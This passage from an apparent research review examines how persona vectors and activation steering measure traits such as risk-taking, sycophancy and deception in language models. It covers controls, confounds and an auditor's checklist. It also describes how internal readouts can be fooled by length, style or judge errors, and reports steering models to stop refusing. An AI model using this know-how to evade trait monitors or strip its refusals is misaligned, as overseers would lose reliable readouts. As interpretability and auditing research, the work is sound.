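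Adding almost any large vector will change a model's output, so the test needs a control. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) also steered each model with eight random directions. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random directions. Strong steering also garbles the text. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared methods only at strengths where a judge gave the replies at least 75 out of 100 for coherence. Within that limit, standard steering of Qwen3-8B brought the hallucination score to 98.7 but the evil score only to 3.3.

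Steering can change how a model talks more than what it does, so the choice of outcome measure also matters. In a game where the model had cost another player $100 and could make amends, the strongest altruism steering tripled the judge's altruism ratings but raised the payment by only half. Sun and Zhang found that steering with a forgiveness vector made the model sound more forgiving in several games but made its choices less forgiving.

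A direction that fails the test may still be useful for reading a trait. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) fitted directions to the Big Five scores of 406 fictional characters. Projections onto these directions cleanly separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait. Steering with the directions reliably changed which statements the model picked from a list, but had little influence on open-ended writing.

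Passing the test also doesn't make the projection a valid score. Suppose that in the three-number example the later layers ignore the third number. Steering with (2, 0, 0) then has exactly the same effect as steering with (2, 0, 2), but the two directions rank some replies in opposite orders. A reply at (1.5, 1, 0) scores 1.5 along the first direction and 1.06 along the second, while a reply at (1, 1, 2) scores 1 and 2.12.

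Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that infinitely many vectors steer equally well whenever some directions have no effect on later layers. The proof covers steering weak enough that the output changes in proportion to it. Their experiments are less convincing. In one case, two vectors more than 90 degrees apart gave similar outputs, which would also happen if neither had much effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide better evidence. Their earliest vectors steered the finished model effectively, even though their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

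Steering strength doesn't translate directly into an amount of behaviour either. Jin and colleagues trained a controller that replaces the fixed vector and measured how judged behaviour rose with the controller's strength. To reach a judged score of 60 in Qwen3-8B, they needed a strength of 1.22 for evil, 0.87 for sycophancy and 0.61 for hallucination. Projections need their own calibration, against judged scores of replies that the auditor didn't use to build the vector. A simpler first check is whether positive and negative replies separate along the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that poor separation also predicts unreliable steering.

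The procedure requires the model's weights, a judge and computing time. Most of the computing time goes into steering at different layers and strengths, which took Zeng and colleagues between 3 and 13 hours per trait on a single data-centre GPU. Once the vector exists, scoring a reply takes one run of the model over the text and one dot product.

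## Does it matter whether a direction is built from persona prompts, questionnaire items or the model's own choices?

A researcher can build a trait direction from several kinds of material. The persona-vector recipe contrasts replies that a model writes under opposite instructions. Other methods contrast descriptions based on a personality inventory, pairs of opposite words such as "cruel" and "kind", or decisions the model makes in a game. In a detailed comparison on risk-taking, these materials did not all give similar directions, which would be unexpected if a model represented the trait in a single way. Some directions changed how a model described itself and others changed what it chose, depending largely on the source material.

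### Nine directions for risk-taking

Kocielnik and colleagues compared nine methods of building a direction in the steering study that used random directions as a control. They tried each method in four open-weight models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. The methods fall into four families.

| Family | Methods | Source of the risk-seeking side |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 2 | Commands to take risks in a particular game, or statements of an intention to do so |
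| Own choices | 2 | Rounds of a game in which the model takes more risk |
| Risk descriptions | 3 | Descriptions of someone who gambles, breaks rules or seeks thrills, and a persona vector for "risk-seeking and bold" |
| Big Five profiles | 2 | Descriptions of a personality that goes with risk-taking in people, without any mention of risk |

For most of these methods, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and subtracted the average cautious activation from the average risk-seeking one. For the persona vector, they used the standard method. The Big Five profiles are based on research by Nicholson and colleagues, who found that people who take more risks tend to be more extraverted and open, and less neurotic, agreeable and conscientious.

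The own-choice methods need no description of the trait. For one, the researchers showed a model 32 rounds of a card game with different odds and stakes, and calculated how many cards it would turn over on average in each. They then subtracted the average activation for the 16 most cautious rounds from the average for the 16 boldest. The other trains a classifier on 60 rounds and uses the classifier's weights as the direction.

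The card game is the Columbia Card Task. The player faces 32 face-down cards and knows how many are loss cards. Every other card earns points, but a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. The model says in advance how many cards it will turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART), each pump of a balloon earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the player loses the money. The model says in advance how many times it will pump.

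For self-reports, the models answered the BFI-44 and the DOSPERT. The BFI-44 doesn't mention risk, so Kocielnik and colleagues combined its five trait scores according to Nicholson's findings. All 30 DOSPERT items are about risk. The models answered the questionnaires and played the games in separate conversations, so their answers to one could not influence the other.

Instead of sampling answers, the researchers read the probability of each one. Their score for a game was

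log P(more than half the maximum) − log P(half the maximum or less)

where the maximum is the number of cards or pumps allowed. They steered the model toward risk, then away from it at the same strength, and took the difference between the two scores. Suppose the probability of turning more than 16 cards is 0.4 when they steer toward risk and 0.2 when they steer away. The difference is log(0.4/0.6) − log(0.2/0.8) = 0.98. If random directions gave differences around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, this effect would be 9.8 standard deviations, well above the 3.5 that Kocielnik and colleagues required.

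### Self-reports and choices respond to different directions

The median effects, in standard deviations of the random directions' effects, were:

| Family | Choices in the games | Questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 on the BFI-44, 33.4 on the DOSPERT |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Five of the nine methods, including the persona vector, build a direction from descriptions of a person. These directions did not beat random directions at changing the model's choices in any of 40 tests (five methods, four models and two games). On the two questionnaires, they beat random directions at changing the model's answers in 31 of 40 tests. Making a model describe itself as a risk-taker therefore did not reliably make it take risks in the games.

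The own-choice directions changed choices in all 16 tests but had little effect on the questionnaires. Each direction worked almost only in the game it was built from. One built from BART choices shifted the BART score by 1.63 and the card-game score by only 0.03. Across models and methods, an own-choice direction kept about 7 percent of its effect in the other game. The rounds in which a model is bold also have different odds and stakes from those in which it is cautious, so the direction may partly represent how favourable a round looks. Either way, these directions don't measure a general willingness to take risks, which is what an auditor would want to measure.

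Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether the descriptions failed to change choices only because the steering was too weak. They raised the strength to eight times the standard level for four of the five description-based methods, leaving out the persona vector. The average effect on choices never exceeded 1.3 standard deviations. A few combinations of model and game responded, but not always as intended. For instance, Qwen became more cautious in the card game when steered with descriptions of a risk-taker.

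They also gave the models the same texts as system prompts, which typically had 11 times the effect of steering at the standard strength. For each text, they calculated what share of its combined effect on choices and self-reports fell on choices. The median share was 0.51 for task instructions and 0.15 for descriptions. Descriptions thus mainly change self-reports even when their effect is strong, which fits Han and colleagues' finding that telling a model to be agreeable barely affected its sycophancy. But a 0.15 share of a large effect still changes choices somewhat, so the 0 of 40 result doesn't mean that descriptions never influence behaviour.

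The researchers recorded the own-choice directions at the moment of decision but most of the description-based ones on neutral text, so a difference between the two kinds could come from the source of the direction or from where it was recorded. The prompts also help with this problem, because they don't depend on where activations are recorded, yet the methods ranked in a similar order with them (correlation 0.62).

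Kocielnik and colleagues built directions from questionnaire items by contrasting a model's activations when an item had the answer 5 with those when it had the answer 1. On the BFI-44, the resulting direction had a larger effect than any of the nine risk directions. A similar direction from DOSPERT items was almost perpendicular to the one from descriptions of risky behaviour, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.04. Agreeing with statements about risk and being told to act like a risk-taker therefore correspond to different directions in the activations, even though both change questionnaire scores. Shared wording may still explain some of the Big Five profiles' effect on the BFI-44, since both contain words such as "talkative".

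### Removing shortcuts from the directions

Directions built from task instructions were the only ones that changed both choices and self-reports. They may not capture a real disposition toward risk, however, because one of the instructions is "Flip as many cards as possible". A direction built from that sentence could raise the number of cards flipped just by making large numbers more likely.

To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for shortcuts, meaning surface features that could produce the same result without any change in risk-taking. One contrasts "Always turn over many cards" with the same sentence about few cards. Another contrasts instructions to choose large or small numbers in reply to unrelated questions, such as how many copies to print. Others capture the format of a rating scale or agreement with questionnaire items. The researchers then removed these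 features from each risk direction v:

v′ = v − Σ (v · q) q

Here the vectors q have length 1, are perpendicular to one another and span the twelve shortcut directions. Suppose a model has two numbers per token, v is (0.6, 0.8) and the only shortcut is q = (1, 0). Then v · q is 0.6, and v′ is (0, 0.8). Steering with v′ no longer pushes the model along the shortcut.

After the removal, directions built from task instructions kept 32 percent of their effect on choices (95 percent confidence interval 18 to 47), while those built from the model's own choices kept 74 percent (69 to 80). The cleaned task-instruction directions no longer beat the random ones at any strength. Most of the loss came from removing features related to quantity, and removing the rating-scale format made no difference. The direction for turning over many cards moved the card-game score more than the direction from the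 command to take maximum risks (2.9 against 1.9).

This test may be too harsh on the task instructions. In both games, a player takes more risk by choosing a larger number, so removing quantity also removes part of the instructed behavior. A game in which the riskier option is the smaller number would separate risk from quantity. The effects on self-reports shrank less. Task instructions, risk descriptions and Big Five profiles each kept 64 to 66 percent of them.

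Kocielnik and colleagues also compared the angles between directions, and found that those that change choices were nearly perpendicular to those that change self-reports. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so unrelated directions would be expected to have a cosine similarity near 0. Removing the self-report directions from the others had little effect. Directions built from task instructions kept 97 percent of their influence on choices, and those built from the model's own choices kept 92 percent.

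The task-instruction and own-choice directions are nearly perpendicular to each other, yet both change the model's choices. Several unrelated directions can evidently produce the same outcome, so perpendicular directions are weak evidence that the model has one representation for what it says about risk and another for what it does.

The effects also depend on shared processing later in the model. In another test, the researchers left the steering vector intact but deleted the directions of one family from the model's activations at every layer. Steering with a different family that affects the same outcome then lost 39 to 68 percent of its effect, depending on the family. Part of this loss may reflect damage to the model's ability to produce any numerical answer. Deleting the twelve shortcut directions in the same way removed almost all of steering's effect on self-reports, but it also shifted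 the unsteered model's answers.

Kocielnik and colleagues combined a direction that changes a model's choices with one that changes its self-reports. They could usually make the choices and self-reports move together or in opposite directions, so they consider agreement between a model's words and actions weak evidence that both have the same internal cause.

The study covers only one trait, and risk-taking may be an especially difficult one. Frey and colleagues found in a large study of people that different risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but behavioural tasks agreed only weakly with the questionnaires and with each other. All four models are also small by current standards. They rarely answered with a bare number in BART, so their BART scores are based on about 4 percent of the output probability.

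For an auditor, the main limitation is that the study tested steering, not reading. A direction that fails to change a choice might still predict it, as Frising and Balcells' results with personality adjectives suggest. One could test this by projecting the activations recorded just before each decision onto the persona vector and checking whether higher projections go with riskier choices. Kocielnik and colleagues' results are a reason to run that check before relying on a persona vector to measure behaviour, but they don't show how it would turn out.

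### Persona vectors in scenarios and games

In other experiments, persona vectors affected more than self-reports. *PERSONA* reports vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait in Qwen2.5-7B, such as outgoing and solitary. The researchers steered the model at strengths from −1 to 2 and measured its scores on a version of the BFI-44. For most traits, scores rose roughly in proportion to the strength, with correlations above 0.9. The vector for "dependable" was an exception, probably because the model already scored near the top of the scale.

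The researchers turned the questionnaire items into everyday situations, such as preparing for a job interview the next morning, and asked the model how it would handle them. GPT-4.1-mini then rated each answer from 1 to 5, so these scores are not self-reports. On a sample of 200 answers, its ratings correlated with those of three human experts at 0.91 on average, which makes them a reasonable measure of how the text comes across.

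An effect can correlate with strength above 0.9 without being proportional to it. On a separate set of questions, the judge's 0-to-100 scores for nervousness were 6.6, 13.0, 45.6 and 96.8 at strengths of −1, 0, 1 and 2. These scores correlate with strength at 0.95, but the last increase is eight times the first. Traits also differ in how easily they change. At strength 1, the "careless" vector raised the score for carelessness from 2.8 to 83.8, while the "self-interested" vector raised the score for self-interest only from 7.7 to 12.6.

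An answer about what one would do before an interview is still a description of behaviour. Sun and Zhang asked for an actual decision, and their altruism vector made the model much more generous in the Dictator Game. Description-based directions failed in Kocielnik and colleagues' risk games, and two differences between the experiments may explain the different results. Sun and Zhang built their vector from replies to 50 moral dilemmas about topics such as giving to charity and helping coworkers, which are close to the decision in the game. Their model also wrote a short justification with its decision, so altruistic language could influence the amount, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues read the number with no text around it.

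When Sun and Zhang steered the model strongly away from altruism, it also offered more money in the Dictator Game and in a bargaining game, so altruism alone doesn't explain the increase in generosity. Strong steering in either direction may disturb the model enough to change its offers.

One game shows why their forgiveness vector made the model's words more forgiving but its choices less so. The model decided how much money to send to a partner who had betrayed it before. The money would triple on the way, and the partner would decide how much to return. Without steering, the model tended to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and mention the possible gains. With strong steering toward forgiveness, it wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent only around $30 as a cautious first step. The judge rated such replies as highly forgiving, although the model was sending less. The standard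 recipe selects a vector by how much steering raises a judge's score, so it could select one that pushes choices the wrong way.

It also matters whose behaviour the examples describe. Sun and Zhang built one vector from situations in which the model decides whether to be generous, and another from situations in which it predicts whether someone else will be. Steering with the second vector changed the model's predictions about other players more than steering with the first did. "Altruism" can therefore refer to at least two partly distinct directions in the same model.

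### Directions for 385 traits

Trait directions also overlap. In *PERSONA*, the vectors for calm and dependable had a cosine similarity of 0.75, and those for outgoing and careless had 0.64. These pairings resemble common stereotypes about people. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) tested on a much larger scale whether a model's trait directions relate to each other in the way that people associate traits.

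The human data come from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters from 1 to 100 on scales between two opposites, such as cowardly and brave. They include 77 million ratings from 3.4 million quiz sessions. Two scales are closely related if characters who score high on one also tend to score high on the other.

Geng and colleagues built a direction in Qwen2.5-7B for each scale. They told the model to play a character known for one end of the scale, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning", and gave it situations in which people at the two ends would act differently. They used five characters per end, ten situations and three replies to each, and kept only replies that a judge placed clearly at the intended end. The rest followed the persona-vector recipe, and the procedure worked for 385 scales.

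They then correlated every scale with every other, once using the human ratings and once using the directions. This gave two lists of 73,920 correlations each, which correlate with each other at 0.77. None of 10,000 random shuffles of the trait labels came close to that figure. Synonyms account for only a little of the agreement, since the correlation was still 0.71 after they left out pairs of scales that people treat as nearly interchangeable.

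A more serious concern is that the model may have memorized these characters. Its training data probably included a lot of writing about them, and the human ratings describe the same characters. Geng and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with instructions that named only the trait. On the 220 scales where they could compare the methods, the correlation was 0.775 with character names and 0.635 without them. The model therefore reproduces much of the human pattern even without the names.

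On 54 of the scales, one end was morally worse than the other. When the instructions named only the trait, the model produced too few clear replies at the worse end of 18 of these scales. When the instructions also named a character, it produced enough for all 54.

Two dimensions account for 59 percent of the variation among the directions. One runs roughly from ignorant and lazy to knowledgeable and diligent, and the other from cold and cruel to warm and kind. In the 1960s, psychologists found the same two dimensions, which they call competence and warmth, in people's impressions of personality.

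The directions also work on text that the model didn't write. Geng and colleagues ran quotations from 256 other fictional characters through the model and compared the activations with all 385 directions. For the median character, the resulting profile correlated with human ratings at 0.33, or at 0.40 on the 195 scales where the model and people agreed best. The method failed for characters who talk differently from how they act. Little John's blunt lines made him appear cold and selfish, although people rate him as a warm companion, and Aladdin's clever talk made him appear studious and disciplined.

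All this shows that the model represents how traits relate to each other, but it doesn't show which traits the model has. An author can know how a cruel person differs from a kind one without being cruel, and a direction captures only that difference. Suppose a model's activations along some axis average 5 when it plays kind characters and 1 when it plays cruel ones. The difference is 4 whether its ordinary replies average 4.5 or 1.5. Two models with very different characters could therefore have identical trait directions and match the human ratings equally well.

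To learn about a model's own character, an auditor would have to project the replies the model writes without an assigned role onto these directions. Geng and colleagues did not do this or test whether the model uses the directions when it writes. Their results come from a single model, but they make it more plausible that a direction labelled "kind" represents something close to what people mean by the word, which is necessary for a projection onto it to measure kindness.

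## What can make an internal readout measure the wrong thing?

A direction may match what people mean by "kind" and still give misleading scores. The auditor may have read it at an unsuitable layer, or built it from kind replies that were also longer than the replies they were compared with. The activations may reflect the user's kindness instead of the model's. None of these errors is visible in the score, so an auditor has to test for each.

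### Layer and token position

Traits are easier to read at some layers than at others. *DPN-LE* (2026) found that activations for high and low levels of the Big Five traits separated only from layer 12 onward in Llama-3-8B and layer 14 onward in Qwen2.5-7B, and more clearly in deeper layers. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) covered political and ethical views as well as the Big Five. In three 32-layer models, it found large differences only in the last third of the layers.

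A vector's direction and length also change with depth. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that persona vectors from different layers resemble one another only from layer 20 onward in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 onward in Llama-3.1-8B. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), the length of one vector in a Llama model, which is the gap between the positive and negative averages, grew from 0.1 at the start to 4.9 at layer 20 and 61 at layer 32. A difference of 2 between two replies is therefore large at layer 20 and negligible at layer 32.

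The exact layer may matter little for reading, as long as it is within the right range. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested three concepts, including truthfulness and sentiment, at ten depths in three models. On average, a layer slightly before the middle gave an AUC within 0.004 of the best layer's.

The best layer for steering can be far from the best one for reading. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, built emotion directions in three models that process text, sound and images. The best layer for reading was 29 to 100 percent of the way through the model, while the best layer for steering was always between 48 and 74 percent. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, emotions were easiest to read at the last layer. Steering toward joy there raised a classifier's joy score by 0.02, no more than a random direction did, while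 steering at four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55. Part of this gap comes from using four layers instead of one, since steering at only one of the four raised the score by 0.15.

A trait can be easy to read at a late layer but hard to steer there, probably because the layer holds the result of nearly all the model's processing and few later steps remain for an added vector to influence. Information can also be present in a form that adding a vector doesn't affect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that a small neural network could recover facts from the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, yet steering there had no effect on the model's answers. Steering at the middle layer did work for refusal in another model.

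The usual persona-vector recipe chooses a layer by how well steering works there, but a trait may be easier to read at a different layer. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, could read sycophancy best at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B but steer it best at layers 6 to 10. For deception the two nearly coincided, with reading best at layer 12 and steering best at layers 11 to 15.

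The best token position varies too. In Bajwa and Poesio's test for high-stakes conversations, averaging over all tokens gave an AUC of up to 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the last token. The last token was best for sycophancy, where the replies followed a template and differed mainly in their final words, so averaging diluted the difference. An auditor can check the choice of layer and position by scoring the same new replies at several of each and seeing whether the ranking of the replies changes.

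### Topic, style and length

In the earlier example with one number each for trait, topic and length, longer positive replies changed the persona vector from (2, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 1). A long neutral reply can then get the same score as a short reply that shows the trait:

| Reply | Activation | Score on (2, 0, 0) | Score on (2, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, shows the trait | (1.5, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 1.34 |
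| Long, neutral | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1.34 |

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that replies written under a persona instruction are systematically longer than replies without one, so a readout meant to measure persona can easily measure length instead. It can also pick up style. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared a set of persona directions with sets for style and topic, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical sets. The overlap was 0.18 with style and 0.10 with topic, compared with about 0.002 for random sets, so the persona directions were mostly distinct from style but still shared some overlap with it.

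Another possible shortcut is for a sycophancy probe to detect agreement and ignore whether the user's claim is true. Bajwa and Poesio tried to prevent this by including honest agreement with true claims, which made up 29 percent of their non-sycophantic examples. A probe that detected only agreement would still have an AUC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.86. Their best probe reached 0.98 on the kinds of claims it was trained on, but only 0.88 on arithmetic. If the arithmetic examples had a similar mix, 0.88 is barely better than detecting agreement alone. They didn't measure how well the probes separated sycophancy from honest agreement, which would have shown whether the probes detected more than agreement.

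One remedy is to match the examples for length. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* keeps only pairs in which one reply is 0.8 to 1.2 times as long as the other, and separately adjusts for length with a regression. But matching can also remove part of the trait. A flattering reply, for example, may be longer because it contains extra praise. The adjustment is also worth checking, because Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found that his own "length-controlled" measure still correlated with length.

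A second remedy is to subtract surface directions from the persona vector, as Kocielnik and colleagues did with their twelve shortcuts. A third is to give less weight to features that vary widely among replies of the same kind. Sadeghi and Becker used the formula

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the plain difference between the two averages, and Σ describes how much activations vary within each group. I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how strong the adjustment is. A very large λ gives back the plain difference.

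Suppose in the example λ is close to 0, the three numbers vary independently, and the variance within each group is 1 for trait and 4 for length. The direction becomes (2/1, 0, 1/4), or (2, 0, 0.25). The short reply that shows the trait now scores 1.49 and the long neutral one 0.37. The adjustment fails if length varies little within each group. If the variance of length were 0.25, the direction would be (2, 0, 4), which mostly measures length.

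In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that worked best for steering was closer to the plain difference than the one that worked best for reading. A persona vector is a plain difference, so the standard method of building one may suit steering better than measurement. But the plain difference at the last token was Bajwa and Poesio's best detector of sycophancy, so the pattern isn't universal.

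### Correlated traits and general drift

A direction for one trait can also pick up another trait if the two directions are not orthogonal. In *PERSONA*, the calm and dependable vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.75, so moving an activation 2 units along the calm vector would raise its dependability score by 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports a similarity of −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism, so a more agreeable reply would score lower on neuroticism.

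The overlap may come partly from the instructions used to build the vectors. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), telling each of the eight models to be risk-seeking also shifted its answers to 16 items the researchers had classed as outside the trait. A persona vector built from such an instruction could include those extra shifts.

A single dimension accounted for 37 percent of the variation among the 385 trait directions that Geng and colleagues built. When they removed it, the correlation with human trait associations fell from 0.76 to 0.61, so the directions still held a good deal of more specific information.

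An auditor can check for overlap by subtracting the related directions and measuring again. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) does this for three components of empathy, removing from each whatever it shares with the other two. Subtracting too much can damage the direction. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, making all five trait directions perpendicular weakened steering substantially, so the researchers separated only pairs with a similarity above 0.5. If the test involves steering, the auditor should also measure neighbouring traits. Goyal and Daumé show in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that a steered model can stay fluent and capable while related behaviour changes.

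Fine-tuning creates a similar problem when an auditor compares two versions of a model. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned toward a different trait. About half the length of each copy's change in activations came from a shift that all the copies shared. Even copies trained toward opposite behaviours had changes with positive cosine similarity. An auditor could mistake this shared shift for a change in sycophancy. Training another copy on harmless examples would show how much fine-tuning alone moves the sycophancy score. The shared shift may be smaller in a model that has already had chat training, unlike Qwen3-8B-Base.

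### A neutral state off the line

Some methods treat a model's ordinary behaviour as a point between two extremes. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measure how far the average activation of neutral replies, n, lies along the line from the negative average, n⁻, to the positive one:

c = (n − n⁻) · v / (v · v)

They limit c to the range from 0 to 1, then convert it to a trait score using a judge's average ratings of the negative and positive replies, s⁻ and s⁺:

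score = s⁻ + c(s⁺ − s⁻)

In the three-number example, let v be (2, 0, 0), n⁻ be (0, 1, 0) and the judge's ratings be 10 and 90. Neutral replies at (1, 1, 0) give c = 0.5 and a score of 50. Neutral replies at (1, 1, 4) also score 50, although they lie 4 units off the line, twice the distance between the two extremes. Replies at (−1, 1, 0) lie beyond the negative end, but the limit on c gives them a score of 10, the same as the negative replies.

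Neutral replies may well lie off the line between the two extremes, because the replies at both extremes follow trait instructions and neutral ones do not. Lacking a trait also differs from having its opposite. Cintas and colleagues note that a conservative would not necessarily accept a statement that a liberal would reject.

Ma and colleagues found that varying the prompts changed their scores less than it changed questionnaire scores. This stability is useful, but limiting c also makes scores steadier by hiding differences beyond the two ends. An auditor can report c before limiting it, along with the distance from the line, ‖n − n⁻ − cv‖. If that distance is large compared with the length of v, the position between the extremes describes the model poorly.

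### Several directions that steer equally well

Because many directions can steer a model equally well, as Venkatesh and Kurapath proved, successful steering doesn't show which one to read. The proof rests on a short calculation. Weak steering changes the output by approximately αJv, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the activations. If some vector u has no effect on the output, then Ju = 0 and

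J(v + u) = Jv

Adding u can therefore change a reply's score without changing the effect of steering.

To look for this in real models, they added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits in two models. The average difference in trait classifier scores was only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. In a separate test, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the original changed the model's scores for possible next tokens 54 to 105 percent as much as the original steering had. The added vectors therefore affected the output, even though the trait classifier scores barely changed. The experiments don't show how many directions have no effect at all.

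A direction that clearly separates positive from negative examples may still steer poorly. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a correlation of −0.045 between separation and steering effectiveness across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They steered at only one layer, so some vectors might have worked better elsewhere. Still, an auditor should test reading and steering separately. To check whether the data determine a direction well enough for reading, the auditor can build it from two random halves of the examples and by two methods, then compare how the resulting directions rank new replies.

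### The same judge at every step

Researchers often use one judge both to build a direction and to validate it. Sun and Zhang used GPT-4.1-mini to select the replies for their vectors and to rate the steered replies. When Lu and colleagues built vectors for a list of 240 traits, they kept a trait only if at least ten pairs of system prompts produced judge scores that differed by 50 points or more.

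If the judge mistakes politeness for sycophancy, the filter keeps polite replies as positive examples and the vector points toward politeness. Steering with that vector makes replies more polite, so the judge gives them higher sycophancy scores and the vector appears to work. In Ma and colleagues' method, the judge also sets the scale directly. If it rated the positive replies 70 instead of 90, the score of 50 in the example would fall to 40 with no change in the activations.

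Relying on a single judge is risky. At one steering strength in Bajwa and Poesio's study, the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, raised its sycophancy rating of the replies from about 1 to 9.7 out of 10, but its coherence rating fell to 2.9. They didn't compare the judge with human raters, so it is unclear whether the garbled replies were sycophantic. An auditor can have a different model and several people grade a sample that wasn't used to build the direction. Wang and colleagues, for example, added GPT-5.5 as a second judge alongside a small emotion classifier.

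### Traits of the user or a character

To understand a conversation, a model has to represent the people in it. Bajwa and Poesio describe an earlier dashboard that used probes on a chatbot's activations to display its estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The persona differences that Cintas and colleagues found also came from statements the models merely read, such as "I am quiet and don't socialize much". A high malice score could therefore mean that a model is summarising a villain's speech or answering a hostile user.

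Steering can also change how well a model recognises a behaviour without changing its own behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio asked Llama whether the assistant in a transcript was being deceptive, and measured how steering changed the probability of "yes". They also had the steered model write its own replies, which were rated for deception. Steering with the plain difference raised the probability of "yes" on two sets of unfamiliar conversations but barely changed the deception ratings.

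Even if a malice score is averaged only over the model's reply, the user's tokens can still affect it because they influence the reply's activations. To test the score, researchers can keep the reply fixed while changing the user's tone, and separately have the model quote a cruel character and condemn him. If the score rises in either case, it doesn't measure only the model's own malice.

### From chat to agent use

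Researchers usually calibrate directions on short conversations, but many models now work as agents that use tools over many steps. Pinto compared the two settings by steering models to refuse requests or to stop refusing them. He gradually increased the steering strength and estimated where the effect reached its halfway point.

| Model and goal | Chat | Agent | Agent as share of chat |
|---|---|---|---|
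| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusal | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% |
| Gemma-3-12B, more refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |

The required strength rose in one model, fell in others and hardly changed in Qwen2.5-3B, so no single conversion factor would work. Comparing the settings at only one strength can also mislead. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering toward more refusal had 10 times as much effect in the agent setting as in chat at one strength, but 0.84 times as much at another.

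These results concern steering and refusal, so they don't show that projections for character traits shift in the same way. But they make it unsafe to assume that a threshold chosen on chats will work for an agent. An auditor can collect agent transcripts, have people or a judge model rate them, and use the ratings to set a new threshold.

### A checklist of controls

Two of the controls below show how much separation can arise by chance. One replaces the trait direction with random directions. The other randomly reassigns the "positive" and "negative" labels and rebuilds the direction from the new labels.

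The auditor must run these tests on replies that weren't used to build the direction. Suppose activations were pure noise, spread equally over 4,096 numbers. A direction built from 100 replies per group would still separate those same two groups by √(4,096 × (1/100 + 1/100)), or about 9 standard deviations, even though no trait distinguished them. The effect is smaller in real activations, which vary mostly along far fewer directions, but it doesn't disappear.

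A readout should also be tested on replies that differ in kind from those it was trained on. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception tests, the best AUC was 0.99 on conversations that resembled the training examples, where only the instructions separated honest from deceptive cases. The best AUC was 0.71 on role-plays in which the replies themselves differed.

| Control | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
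| Random directions | Score new replies on many random directions | They separate the groups almost as well as the trait direction |
| Shuffled labels | Rebuild the direction many times with random labels | The results on new replies are similar to the original's |
| Matched length and topic | Use the same questions for both groups and pair replies of similar length | Most of the separation disappears |
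| Surface directions removed | Subtract directions for length, format and agreement | The ranking of replies changes substantially |
| Held-out questions | Test new questions, other kinds of conversation and agent transcripts | The AUC falls toward 0.5 |
| Second judge | Have another model and several people grade a sample | Scores match only the judge that selected the examples |
| Several layers | Repeat the scoring at nearby layers and other token positions | The conclusion depends on one choice |

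## Are sparse-autoencoder latents a better source of trait readouts than contrastive directions?

The main advantage of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is that it can reveal a change in character that nobody expected, because it breaks activations into many features without needing a list of traits. An auditor can build a persona vector only for a trait they have already thought of. For such traits, there is little evidence that SAE features give more accurate scores than a contrastive direction.

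### From an activation to a few latents

An SAE is a separate neural network that researchers train on activations from one layer of a language model. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original activation from that list. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), which applies SAEs to sycophancy, gives formulas for both steps. In simpler notation they are

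z = σ(hE + b)

ĥ = zD + c

Here h is the activation, ĥ is the rebuilt version, and each entry of z is how active one latent is. E and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are lists of learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each row of D is one latent's direction in the residual stream. The rebuilt activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's entry in z, plus c.

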